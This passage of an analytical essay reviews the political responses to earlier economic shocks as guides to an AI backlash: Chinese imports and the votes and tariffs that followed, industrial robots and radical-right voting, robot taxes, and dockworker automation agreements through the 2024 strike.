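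Falling unemployment then removed most of the pressure. According to Conversable Economist, the rate was 5.0% when Johnson signed the law creating the commission in August 1964 and 3.8% when the report came out eighteen months later. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the economy was already booming when Congress established the commission, whose task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Bowen conceded that public concerns had changed and that people had begun to worry about inflation as the war in Vietnam grew. He insisted that the underlying problems would stay urgent for many years, but Congress enacted neither the guaranteed income nor the promise of a government job.

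## Chinese imports, American and European votes, and tariffs

Imports from China eliminated up to two million American factory jobs in the 2000s, and in 2018 the American government imposed tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods. The case is only a partial guide to AI because foreign producers, rather than machines, displaced these workers. But economists have measured it more thoroughly than any other episode, from the job losses to the votes and tariffs that followed. Votes shifted within about seven to nine years, and broad tariffs came after about seventeen.

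### The size of the shock

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. The main cause was rising productivity in Chinese factories, as the government dismantled central planning and lowered trade barriers. American policy also helped. In 2000 the United States made permanent its low tariffs on Chinese goods, which had previously needed renewal every year, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. Members of Congress probably did not foresee how many jobs this would eliminate. The boom was largely over by the end of the decade. China's manufacturing exports grew 11.5 percentage points a year faster than the world's between 2000 and 2010, but only 2.8 points faster between 2010 and 2016.

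*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. That was about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment over those years, and only about 1% to 1.5% of all American jobs. If the losses had been spread evenly across the country, they would have been hard to notice.

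The job losses from Chinese imports were concentrated in a few industries, such as textiles, furniture and home electronics, and in the towns that specialised in them, many in low-wage parts of the South. By 2019, a place whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much places typically differ from the average) had lost about one in seven of its manufacturing jobs as a result. More than a third of manufacturing workers lived in places with a shock at least that large.

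Few displaced workers moved to growing towns or industries, although economists had expected them to. Most existing manufacturing workers stayed in the industry until they retired, with slower earnings growth, and others stopped working altogether. According to Autor and colleagues, 56% of the decline in manufacturing employment between 2000 and 2019 came from fewer young people entering the industry.

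The places exposed to Chinese imports eventually gained other jobs, mostly in shops, health care, schools and restaurants. By 2013 there were enough of these jobs to make up for the lost factory jobs, but many paid less. They went largely to women, immigrants and young Hispanic Americans, and most of the original factory workers did not recover.

### Measuring exposure to China

To find out how the shock affected politics, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, used the exposure formula from the first section. Their places were commuting zones, groups of neighbouring counties that form one local labour market. For each industry *j* they measured the national shock as

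*Dⱼ = ΔMⱼ / (Yⱼ + Mⱼ − Xⱼ)*

where *ΔMⱼ* is the growth of American imports from China, and *Yⱼ*, *Mⱼ* and *Xⱼ* are the industry's American output, total imports and exports in 1991. The denominator is the size of the American market before the boom. Suppose American factories shipped $9 billion of furniture in 1991, while the country imported $2 billion and exported $1 billion. The market was then worth $10 billion. If furniture imports from China later grew by $2 billion, the shock to the industry is 20%. Each zone's exposure is the average of these shocks, weighted by the share of its workers in each industry in 2000.

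Their instrument was the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. It would give misleading results if demand changed in the same way in all these countries at once. They combined it with employment figures from 1990, so that workers who left an industry because they expected Chinese competition would not distort the measure.

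They also adjusted for the share of each zone's employment that was in manufacturing, so the comparison is mostly between factory towns, such as one that made furniture and one that made something China did not export in large amounts. The adjustment matters because factory towns in general were losing jobs and changing politically for many reasons. A further adjustment for the share of routine jobs, which are easier to automate, should remove some of the effect of automation.

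Most of their results compare a place more exposed than three quarters of the country with a place more exposed than only one quarter.

### Television, donations and votes

Between 2004 and 2012, the share of the cable news audience watching Fox News, the most conservative of the three main channels, rose by 5.2 percentage points more in places heavily exposed to Chinese imports than in lightly exposed ones. People in exposed places switched to Fox from MSNBC and CNN rather than watching more cable news overall. About four fifths of the long-run effect had appeared by 2008. Over the period to 2016, the effect was two to three times as large among non-Hispanic White households as among others.

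Campaign donations moved towards both extremes. Autor and colleagues ranked donors from liberal to conservative by the candidates they supported, then split them into three groups that had each given the same amount in 2002. By 2010, donations from the most liberal group had grown about 35% more in heavily exposed districts than in lightly exposed ones, and donations from the most conservative group about 23% more. Donations from the moderate group showed no clear difference.

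Exposure to Chinese imports made no difference to which party won seats in the House of Representatives in 2004, 2006 or 2008. It began to help Republicans in the 2010 midterm election, when many members of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, entered Congress. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in heavily exposed districts than in lightly exposed ones, and the effect lasted until at least 2016.

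The Republican share of the vote did not rise in districts exposed to Chinese imports. Republicans seem to have gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points can decide the result, and lost votes in districts that were safe for one party. These estimates are imprecise, but they would explain how Republicans won more seats without winning a larger share of the vote.

Moderate Democrats were the main losers. In counties where most adults were non-Hispanic White, exposure to Chinese imports raised the chances of electing a conservative Republican. In other counties, it raised the chances of electing a liberal Democrat, by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Republicans gained overall because the majority-White counties cover about 86% of districts and because the liberal Democrats mostly replaced other Democrats.

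Autor and colleagues cannot separate two possible explanations for this divergence. Exposed places claimed more government benefits and collected less tax, so different groups may have turned to whichever politicians they expected to defend their share of public money. Hardship may also have strengthened people's attachment to their own ethnic group, which politicians could exploit.

The effect on presidential elections was small. Between 2000 and 2008, heavily exposed counties shifted towards the Republican candidate by about 0.9 percentage points more than lightly exposed ones. Between 2000 and 2016, the difference was about 1.0 point. But in a separate calculation, the same economists estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if the shock had been half as large and nothing else had changed. Donald Trump led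 by fewer than 80,000 votes in total across the three states, so many other things could also have changed the result.

Autor and colleagues call their evidence for a political realignment "strong though not definitive". That may be a little generous to the electoral results, several of which only just reach or narrowly miss statistical significance. The division by race also makes false positives more likely, as they acknowledge, and research on presidential elections from 1992 to 2008 pointed in the opposite direction. The evidence is more convincing as a whole than in any single part, because television viewing, donations and seats in Congress all changed in the same places.

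### Brexit and western Europe

In June 2016, five months before Trump's victory, Britain voted by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2018) compared British regions by their exposure to three decades of growth in Chinese imports, using Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the vote to leave by about two percentage points, according to a summary of the research in VoxEU's *Globalisation and Brexit*. Colantone and Stanig argue that the cause was displacement without effective compensation for those who lost out.

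An earlier estimate was much larger. In the region of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire, 56% of voters chose to leave, against 28% in Inner London. Good Authority's *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Why?* attributed at least 18 points of this 28-point gap to Chinese imports. At two points per standard deviation, the two regions' exposure to those imports would have to differ by about nine standard deviations to account for 18 points, which is hardly plausible. London also differs from the Midlands in education, age and many other ways, so the smaller estimate is more credible.

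*Not so far east* replicated the result for Chinese imports but found a larger effect for imports from central and eastern Europe, so China may not have been the most important source of import competition in the referendum. Many migrants to Britain also came from central and eastern Europe, and part of the larger effect may reflect feelings about migration.

Colantone and Stanig also studied elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. As Autor and colleagues report, the regions more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards nationalist and isolationist parties, and separate studies of Germany, France and Italy found similar shifts to the right. The European evidence calls for some caution, because when Park corrected and reran one such study, its result was no longer statistically significant.

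The policy consequences in Europe were quite different from those in America. Leaving the European Union did not restrict Chinese goods, and the tariffs Britain set from 2021 were slightly lower overall than the EU's. The EU mostly imposed duties on particular products, such as Chinese electric cars in 2024. If Chinese competition did help decide the referendum, the backlash greatly affected Britain but did not limit that competition.

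### Objections to the economic explanation

Cheaper imports also benefited everyone who bought a shirt or a television, and many economists think these gains outweighed the losses for the country as a whole. The gains matter for interpreting the votes, because a comparison between places leaves out anything that affected them all equally. If low prices made voters everywhere a little more content, exposed towns could have moved to the right relative to other towns while the country as a whole moved much less.

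The usual reply is that people notice a closed factory more than a slightly cheaper shirt. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had strong political effects because it hit particular towns and groups hard, while new technology affected rich cities as well as factory towns. This may be one reason voters blame foreigners more readily than they blame machines.

A second objection is that one percentage point in a presidential election is a small effect for a subject that has received so much attention. The point about close elections only partly answers this, because it makes the outcome depend as much on chance as on trade. But a small net effect can also hide larger shifts, and Jones, Menendez and Owen (2026) warn that estimates of this kind add together political effects that offset one another. For example, a measure of the average American donor's politics would have missed much of the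 growth in donations at both ends of the political spectrum.

The most serious rival explanation is that people voted for Trump or Brexit for cultural reasons, because they disliked immigration and social change, and that lost factory jobs had little to do with it. Attitudes to immigration were closely related to the Brexit vote. But in the working-paper version of their study, Colantone and Stanig (2016) found that these attitudes tracked a region's exposure to Chinese imports more closely than its level of immigration. Neither the number of immigrants in a region nor the number of recent arrivals was associated with a higher vote to leave. American research seems consistent with this. The political scientist James Bisbee found that people living near businesses hit by Chinese competition developed more negative attitudes about trade. Grossmann, who interviewed Bisbee in *Did Chinese trade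 competition increase nativism and elect Trump*, adds that trade shocks also affect people's cultural and racial views.

The two explanations are compatible. Job losses seem to have made voters more discontented, while race and identity influenced which candidates benefited. So votes can shift after job losses without moving towards a party that wants to limit the cause of those losses.

### From votes to tariffs

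Sitting members of Congress responded to the job losses by changing how they voted on trade. *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) examined House votes between 1990 and 2010. Members from districts with more Chinese competition voted for more protection on trade bills but did not change how they voted on anything else. They were no more likely than other members to lose their seats or to face a challenger from their own party. The shift toward protection was largest where incumbents were most at risk of losing an election, and it was about the same in safe Republican districts as in safe Democratic ones.

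Feigenbaum and Hall conclude that incumbents protected themselves by taking the position on trade that their voters wanted. If so, the absence of any effect on seats before 2010 may mean that representatives had already done what voters wanted on the issue that mattered most to them, not that voters were indifferent. After the financial crisis, when Republicans began to win these districts, votes on trade bills may no longer have been enough to protect incumbents. *From Tiananmen to outsourcing*, a study of congressional voting on China, also found that legislators from hard-hit districts took positions hostile to China.

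For years these positions produced only narrow limits. In 2005 China agreed to restrict many of its clothing and textile exports to the United States until the end of 2008. In 2009 President Barack Obama put a three-year tariff on Chinese tyres. In 2010 the House passed a bill that would have allowed extra duties on goods from countries with undervalued currencies, but the Senate did not vote on it. The next year the Senate passed a similar bill, but the House did not take it up.

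The main obstacle was that the leaders of both parties supported open trade. Republicans had done so since the 1950s, so when exposed districts began to elect more Republicans, they strengthened a party whose leaders did not want broad tariffs. In the 2016 campaign, Trump and Bernie Sanders, the runner-up for the Democratic nomination, both opposed further trade integration and demanded more protection for factory workers. Trump won, and as president he could raise tariffs under laws that Congress had passed decades earlier, so he did not need a new majority there.

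*Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2025) traces the tariffs that followed. In February 2018 the United States put tariffs on washing machines and solar panels, and in March on steel and aluminium from most countries. That summer and autumn it imposed a 10% tariff on a wide range of Chinese goods, and in 2019 it raised this to 25% and extended it to more products. In less than two years, the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1% to 21.0%. China retaliated at each stage, and its average tariff on American goods rose from 8.0% to 21.8%.

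The table counts the lags from 2001, when Chinese imports began to rise most steeply.

| Year | Political result | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Limits on Chinese clothing and textiles | 4 |
| 2008 | Small shift to the Republicans in presidential votes | 7 |
| 2009 | Tariff on Chinese tyres | 8 |
| 2010 | Exposed districts elect more Republicans to the House | 9 |
| 2016 | Brexit referendum and Trump's election | 15 |
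| 2018 | Broad tariffs on Chinese goods | 17 |

The last of these lags is very long compared with current forecasts of AI progress, but the narrow limits show that a government can protect a single industry much sooner.

It is hard to know how much the lost jobs contributed to the 2018 tariffs. Trump had complained about foreign competition since the 1980s, when his main target was Japan, and his government also justified the tariffs by citing national security and China's treatment of American technology. The job losses probably mattered mostly because they helped a candidate with his views win. If the calculation for Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan is right, a smaller import shock would have led to a different president and perhaps no broad tariffs. But President Joe Biden left the tariffs largely in place, so by then they no longer depended on Trump. They rose again in 2025, after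 Trump returned to office.

### Did the tariffs bring the jobs back?

The tariffs worked as a limit in that they reduced imports, especially from China, but they did not restore the jobs. According to Autor and colleagues, employment and earnings did not rise significantly in places with more protection, either during the trade war or in the years to 2023. In their central estimate for the period to 2019, the tariffs raised the share of adults with a job by 0.11 percentage points in the average place, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Foreign retaliation lowered that share by about the same amount.

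Protected industries did sell more, but about half of the increase in manufacturing sales came from higher prices. Companies also invested more in buildings and equipment without spending significantly more on wages. Some paid more for steel and other materials because of the same tariffs. The tariffs also came too late for many of the people who had lost their jobs. A furniture worker who was 50 when his factory closed in 2003 was 65 when the tariffs began in 2018.

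Farmers received help much faster than factory workers had received protection. From the spring of 2018, China and other countries aimed much of their retaliation at American farm products. The US government was paying farmers compensation by that autumn and had distributed more than $23 billion by early 2020. This money went to people harmed by the tariffs themselves, which made the tariffs easier to keep.

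At first the tariffs seemed to be a political mistake. Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024) found that in the 2018 midterm election Republicans lost support in counties exposed to retaliation and gained no appreciable support in counties that the tariffs protected. The farm payments offset little of the loss. They calculate that Republicans would have lost ten fewer House seats without the trade war.

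The later presidential elections show the opposite effect. Autor and colleagues estimate that import tariffs raised Trump's share of the vote in 2020 and 2024 by about 0.9 percentage points in a place with average protection, while the effects of retaliation and farm payments were small and nearly cancelled each other out. The 2018 result may differ because many Republican members of Congress still opposed the tariffs then and came to support them only in 2019. Protected places also leaned Republican before the tariffs, and although the estimates adjust for earlier results and trends, they may not fully correct for this.

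The gains were largest where Chinese competition had done the most damage in the 2000s. People in places the tariffs protected did not search for news about tariffs more than other Americans, and they were no more likely to report that their incomes had risen. It therefore seems unlikely that they voted for Trump because they mistakenly thought the tariffs had made them better off. Autor and colleagues suggest that they valued the attempt to protect American jobs even though it had not brought any back. If so, a government can win votes with a limit that comes too late to help the people who lost their jobs.

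## Industrial robots and the vote for populist parties

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that do physical work, such as welding, packing or assembly, without a human operator. Companies in rich countries have installed them in fast-growing numbers since the early 1990s. In western Europe, people and regions more exposed to robots voted more for radical-right parties, which combine nationalism with hostility to immigration and usually claim to defend ordinary people against an elite. In the United States, places more exposed to robots shifted towards Donald Trump. Similar shifts followed competition from Chinese imports, but no Western government responded by limiting robots the way Trump limited imports.

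### How many jobs robots displaced

Robots seem to have displaced fewer Americans than Chinese imports did. Frey and colleagues report that the United States had about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015, up from about 1.3 in 2009. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a study of Norwegian workers, cites an estimate that each American robot eliminates about three jobs. On those figures, robots had displaced about 0.5% of workers by 2015, compared with 1% to 1.5% for Chinese imports. This comparison is rough, because the jobs-per-robot estimate comes from robots installed between 1990 and 2007, and later ones may have had a different effect.

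In Germany, each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new jobs in services made up for the loss. Much of the harm fell on people who were not yet working, because factories hired fewer newcomers. *You have been terminated*, a study of robots and taxation, cites research on 17 countries, where robots did not significantly reduce total employment but did reduce low-skilled workers' share of the work.

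### Robots and the radical right in Europe

A person's present job is a poor guide to whether automation has harmed them. Suppose a robot displaces a car worker, who then finds a lower-paid job cleaning a fast-food restaurant. Cleaning is hard to automate, so a measure based on present jobs would class this worker as safe. It would also leave out anyone still unemployed and misclassify young people who would have found a factory job a generation earlier.

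Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, avoided this problem by estimating what work people would probably have done before robots spread. They studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Their measure combines a person's chances of working in each occupation in the older labour market, a score for how easily machines can do each occupation, and the pace at which the country was adopting robots. An earlier version of the study, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), gives the formula, which in simplified symbols is

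*Eᵢ = ΔR × Σⱼ pᵢⱼ θⱼ*

where *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that person *i* would have worked in occupation *j* in the early 1990s, given the person's age, sex, education and region. *θⱼ* is the automation score of that occupation, and *ΔR* is the growth in the country's stock of robots over two years.

Suppose a man who left school at 16 lives in a region that makes cars. In the early 1990s he would have had an even chance of working on an assembly line, which has a score of 0.8, or in a care home, which has a score of 0.2. His vulnerability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. If the number of robots in the country grows by 20%, his exposure is 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.10. A graduate in the same town with a vulnerability of 0.2 has an exposure of 0.04. The man's exposure is the same whether he now works in the car plant, in the care home or not at all.

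More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked, someone more exposed than three quarters of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than someone more exposed than only one quarter. That is a large difference, because average support for these parties was only about 5%. The gap varied by place. In the North region of France in 2002, where exposure was very unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points.

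Exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and democracy. In the earlier version of the study, they also felt less able to influence politics.

These voters might have turned to the radical right for other reasons, but the link remained after Anelli and colleagues adjusted for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing social status, and globalisation. In the 2019 version, adjusting for social class, personal values and attitudes to gay rights reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter. Even that reduction may be too large, since losing a good job can itself make people more hostile to outsiders.

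Such adjustments only partly solve a weakness in the measure. Within one country and one election, the pace of robot adoption is the same for everyone, so the measure ranks voters only by age, sex, education and region. Less-educated men might vote for the radical right more often than other people even in a country without robots, and some of the 3.5 points may reflect that tendency.

The 2019 version also contains a test without this weakness. Anelli and colleagues compared district results in 83 national elections. They measured each region's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the number of robots each industry later installed, and used robot adoption by the same industries in other countries as an instrument. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5.7%. This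 is better evidence that robots themselves changed votes, and the effect is still sizeable.

Voters may also have reacted quickly. The study counted only robots installed in the two years before each election, which suggests a much shorter lag than the seven to nine years for Chinese imports in the United States. But regions that installed many robots in those two years had often been installing them for a decade, so some voters may have been reacting to older losses.

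### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey and colleagues asked whether robots helped Trump to win. They measured the exposure of 722 local labour markets to the robots that American industries added between 2011 and 2015. They compared this exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties between 2012 and 2016. Without any adjustments, the Republican share rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

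Counties with many robots also had lower levels of education and more unemployment, among other differences. After adjusting for these, the size of local manufacturing, exposure to Chinese imports and differences between states, Frey and colleagues still found that each additional unit of exposure, roughly one robot per thousand workers, was associated with a gain of about 0.5 percentage points for Trump. When they used each area's mix of industries in 1980 as an instrument, the estimate rose to 1.3 points. With a second instrument, based on robots in ten European countries, it was 6.8 points, but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

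They used the estimate of 1.3 points to calculate what would have happened if companies had added fewer robots. With a 10% smaller increase in exposure, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, and with a 75% smaller increase, she would also have won Wisconsin. With a 95% smaller increase, she would have won Pennsylvania too, and the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260.

This calculation is too fragile to show that robots decided the election. Clinton needed Pennsylvania, and in the most favourable scenario she wins it by 0.01% of the vote, or about 600 votes. If the true effect were 2% smaller than the estimate, Trump would have kept the state. If it were 0.5 points per unit, as in the comparison without an instrument, Clinton would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would have won by 290 electoral votes to 248.

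The scenario also assumes that nothing else would have changed. Without new robots, some American factories might have lost orders to foreign competitors or moved production abroad, which would have displaced workers in a different way. The calculation for Chinese imports also reverses the result in the same three states. Both calculations could be right because the election was so close, but then neither robots nor imports could be called the main cause of the result.

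The evidence that industrial robots somewhat increased Trump's vote is much stronger than the evidence that they won him the presidency. The smaller effect is consistent with the European results and remains after adjusting for the most obvious alternative explanations.

*Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) found that Trump visited robot-exposed places more often late in the 2016 campaign, while Clinton did not. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with about 0.8 more Trump visits in October and 0.5 more in November, though the October result is only marginally significant. In areas with a lot of manufacturing, exposure was also associated with a slightly more conservative voting record among House members.

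Members of Congress responded differently to Chinese imports. Feigenbaum and Hall found that members from districts hit by Chinese competition changed their votes only on trade bills. Members from districts hit by robots had almost no bills on robots to vote on, and they moved to the right in general.

### Why voters did not turn against robots

Trump promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, many of which machines had taken. He did not promise to restrict robots, and Frey and colleagues note that he barely mentioned technology. In a June 2016 speech at a metal recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, he blamed politicians who had pursued "a policy of globalization" for moving jobs and factories abroad.

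Many Americans knew that machines displace workers. In a 2014 survey of jobless people aged 25 to 54 who were able to work, 35% cited replacement by technology as a reason they were out of work, and 32% cited jobs going overseas. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of adults said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, and 85% favoured restricting machines to dangerous work.

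Support for restricting machines was high, but the issue probably mattered little to most voters. If most had cared strongly about it, a major party would probably have offered such limits.

Experiments help explain why job losses from machines provoke less political anger than other losses. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) showed 5,685 Americans a news story in the summer of 2018. Most read that a garment factory was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk, and the stated cause varied at random. A comparison group read about the same factory with no mention of job losses. Everyone then chose whether the government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lost their jobs, or restrict clothing imports.

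| Cause of the closure | Share who wanted to restrict imports |
|---|---|
| No closure (comparison group) | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Falling demand for the product | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |

The workers lost the same jobs in every version, but people were about twice as likely to want import limits when production moved to Cambodia as when a machine took over. Even when technology was the stated cause, more people wanted import limits than in the comparison group, although such limits would not have prevented the automation. About 70% of the comparison group supported financial help, and support changed little overall, rising clearly only when bad management was to blame.

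Trump's supporters reacted most strongly. The share of them who wanted import limits was 17% in the comparison group, 25% when the factory closed because of technology and 56% when production moved to Cambodia. Among Clinton's firm supporters, the shares were 7%, 8% and 16%. A politician who wanted to mobilise Trump's voters had a good reason to choose trade as an issue.

Di Tella and Rodrik did not offer the option of restricting the technology itself, so their experiment did not measure how many people would have wanted to limit the machines. It shows only that anger about machines partly turns into demands for limits on something else. Participants were also younger and better educated than Americans in general, and the researchers suspect that this made them less protectionist.

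Anelli and colleagues describe a separate experiment that found a similar diversion towards immigrants. Participants deciding whom a company should lay off chose more immigrant workers when the company was cutting jobs because of automation than when it was simply restructuring.

In Zhang's experiments, people were shown evidence that automation threatened jobs more than trade or immigration did, but their views on trade and immigration did not change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Ladreit, then a doctoral student at Bocconi University, found that people supported nationalist policies less once they learned that automation had caused a job loss. The results may differ because Zhang gave people general information about the risk, while Ladreit told them the cause of a particular loss. If a specific explanation is harder to ignore, news reports of AI layoffs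 would influence people more than expert warnings.

Ladreit also found that people did not consider automation especially unfair and thought firms were justified in automating. Reading about automation made them more anxious about American jobs but not about their own. The finding on fairness is hard to reconcile with the Pew survey, in which only 41% said that businesses were justified in replacing workers with better and cheaper machines, though people may tolerate one company's decision to automate and still want a general rule. The finding on anxiety is consistent with the Norwegian study, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure made workers only 2.6% more likely to fear that a machine would replace them.

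People's choice of party may depend on whether they think automation threatens their own jobs. In survey data from 15 European countries, people who thought it did leaned towards the left and away from the populist right, while people who worried about its effects on society leaned towards the populist right. This may be consistent with the finding that people exposed to automation vote for the radical right, because many of them don't realise that machines have reduced their job prospects. Those people may blame immigrants or foreign producers instead.

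### Foreigners, employers and unions

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that people care about who gains from a job loss as well as who suffers from it. When a company moves production abroad, foreign workers visibly gain at the expense of local ones. When it buys a robot, the gains go to shareholders, customers and engineers, most of whom voters regard as part of their own country. The large difference between France and Cambodia in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment supports the idea that who gains matters, although people may also have assumed that Cambodian factories treat workers badly.

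Job losses from robots were also harder to see than those from Chinese competition, which could close every furniture factory in a town within a few years. A car plant that buys robots usually stays open and can shrink its workforce by not replacing people who retire. This probably explains some of the silence about robots, but it cannot explain the results of the experiments, in which everyone read about an identical number of visible job losses.

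Companies that adopt robots tend to do well. Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition had caused whole industrial districts to decline, while firms with robots were dynamic and successful, and could in principle pay for redistribution. A government that restricts robots therefore harms some of its most productive companies and the regions that depend on them. Tariffs also hurt some people at home, but a protected industry will lobby for tariffs, whereas employers and displaced workers are usually on opposite sides over robots.

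Unions might have taken up the workers' cause, but they had lost members and influence. In an interview for Dolan (2022), *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he and his co-authors suspected that union decline was part of the reason economic distress had benefited the right. They were still collecting data to test this. Robots may have contributed to the unions' decline by moving jobs from factories, where unions were strong, to services, where they were often weak.

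Weak unions are probably not the whole explanation. German car workers have kept a powerful union, yet Germany uses robots more intensively than any other large European country. Unions mostly represent existing workers, who can benefit if robots keep their employer competitive, while nobody represents the school-leavers the plant would otherwise have hired.

Mainstream left-wing parties also had less to offer displaced workers than they once did. According to the 2019 version of the European study, they had moved closer to the mainstream right on welfare, and tight public budgets made promises of compensation less believable. Exposure to robots reduced support for mainstream parties on both the left and the right. The radical left benefited, but the effect was a third as strong as for the radical right, according to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*.

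The radical right promised in broad terms to protect the nation and restore an older way of life. That could appeal to someone who had lost status because of a robot, even if the party had no policy on robots. Once in office, such a party could satisfy many of its voters by restricting immigration. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, note that politicians have politicized technology less than other economic shocks, but have a growing incentive to claim the issue as technology advances.

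The lack of a foreign culprit has the best experimental support of these explanations, but it mainly explains why voters were less angry about robots than about imports. The success of companies that used robots better explains why governments did so little, since a government that wanted to please displaced workers would have had to act against employers it needed.

### Robot taxes

The most common proposal for slowing automation was a robot tax, a charge on companies that replace workers with machines. It could limit deployment, if it were high enough to discourage purchases, or raise money for compensation. Some radical-right parties proposed taxing companies that adopt robots, according to Anelli and colleagues, but the idea remained marginal.

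The European Parliament considered a robot tax in 2016 and 2017. A draft report by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, suggested that companies might have to disclose how much robots contributed to their results, so that governments could tax them or collect social security contributions. In February 2017 the Parliament asked for European rules on who is liable when a robot causes harm, but it rejected the tax. Its resolution could not have imposed one, because only the European Commission can propose EU laws, and tax measures need the agreement of every member government.

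South Korea went slightly further. In August 2017 its government proposed reducing a tax credit for companies that invested in automation and other productivity equipment. The credit had been worth between 3% and 7% of the investment, depending on company size, and the proposal cut it by up to two percentage points. This only made a subsidy less generous, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. A company that spent 100 million won on a robot would pay at most two million won more in tax. South Korea had about 630 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2016 and about 1,000 in 2021, so the change did not stop their spread.

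Voters gave little support to candidates who made automation a central issue. Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate in the 2017 French presidential election, proposed a robot tax and won 6% of the vote. Marine Le Pen of the radical-right National Front, who campaigned mainly against immigration and the European Union, won 21% in the same round. In the United States, Andrew Yang warned about automation throughout his campaign for the 2020 Democratic nomination. His main proposal was compensation of $1,000 a month for every adult, and he dropped out after the second state had voted.

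Trump took office in January 2017 with the help of voters in robot-exposed counties. That December, he signed a tax law that temporarily let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including robots, in the year they bought it, which made it cheaper to install more robots in those counties.

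## Dockworkers, screenwriters and drivers

Western governments did not limit industrial robots, but workers in a few occupations have fought for their own limits on automation. American dockworkers and Hollywood's writers and actors won theirs in contracts with employers. Drivers have lobbied city and state politicians to require a human in every driverless taxi and lorry, with mixed results. All of these groups acted before the technology they feared had caused mass unemployment in their trades. The limits they won or sought all apply to deployment rather than to the development of AI.

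### The West Coast agreement of 1960

In 1960 dockworkers still moved much of a ship's cargo by hand. On the Pacific coast, union rules limited the size of each load, set a minimum number of men for each gang and sometimes required men to handle the same goods twice. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union gave up most of these rules that October. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union's contract with the coast's employers, let companies change their methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method required, the employers could use their own figure until the dispute procedure settled it.

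In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. Part of the money guaranteed dockworkers a minimum weekly income if the new methods reduced their hours, though not if trade declined. The rest paid for other benefits, such as pensions for men who retired early. The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, which excluded casual workers and anyone who might have joined later. For each day that the union stopped work in breach of the deal, the employers could pay up to $13,650 less into the fund.

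The deal applied from Bellingham, near the Canadian border, to San Diego, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. By 1963 the union was pressing the employers to mechanise faster. Air Freight News reports that members complained that companies had raised output by making them work harder, and demanded forklifts. This is good evidence that compensation can lead workers who might have resisted machines to want them.

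The peace lasted about eleven years, until some 15,000 West Coast dockworkers went on strike in July 1971, mainly over the mechanisation of freight. The strike closed the ports for 134 days in total, with a break after the federal government obtained a court order, and ended in February 1972 as Congress passed a law to impose arbitration. The union did not win back a general power to refuse machines. During a 2019 dispute over a Los Angeles container terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) pointed out that more recent contracts had also allowed automation.

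### The East and Gulf Coast strike of 2024

A different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. It too had accepted compensation for new technology. Under its *Master Contract* with USMX, the employers' alliance, shipping companies still pay four royalties, the first dating from 1960, on containers that union members did not pack or unpack. The royalties normally total $4.50 a ton, so a container with ten tons of goods brings in $45 for extra pay and health care. But by 2024 the ILA also wanted a ban on automated and semi-automated equipment.

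The union went on strike on 1 October 2024. Supply Chain Dive reports that it represents roughly 85,000 workers, but according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, the contract in dispute covers only 24,000 container handlers at 14 ports. Press reports at the time put the number of strikers at about 45,000. Even 85,000 workers is only about 0.05% of the American workforce.

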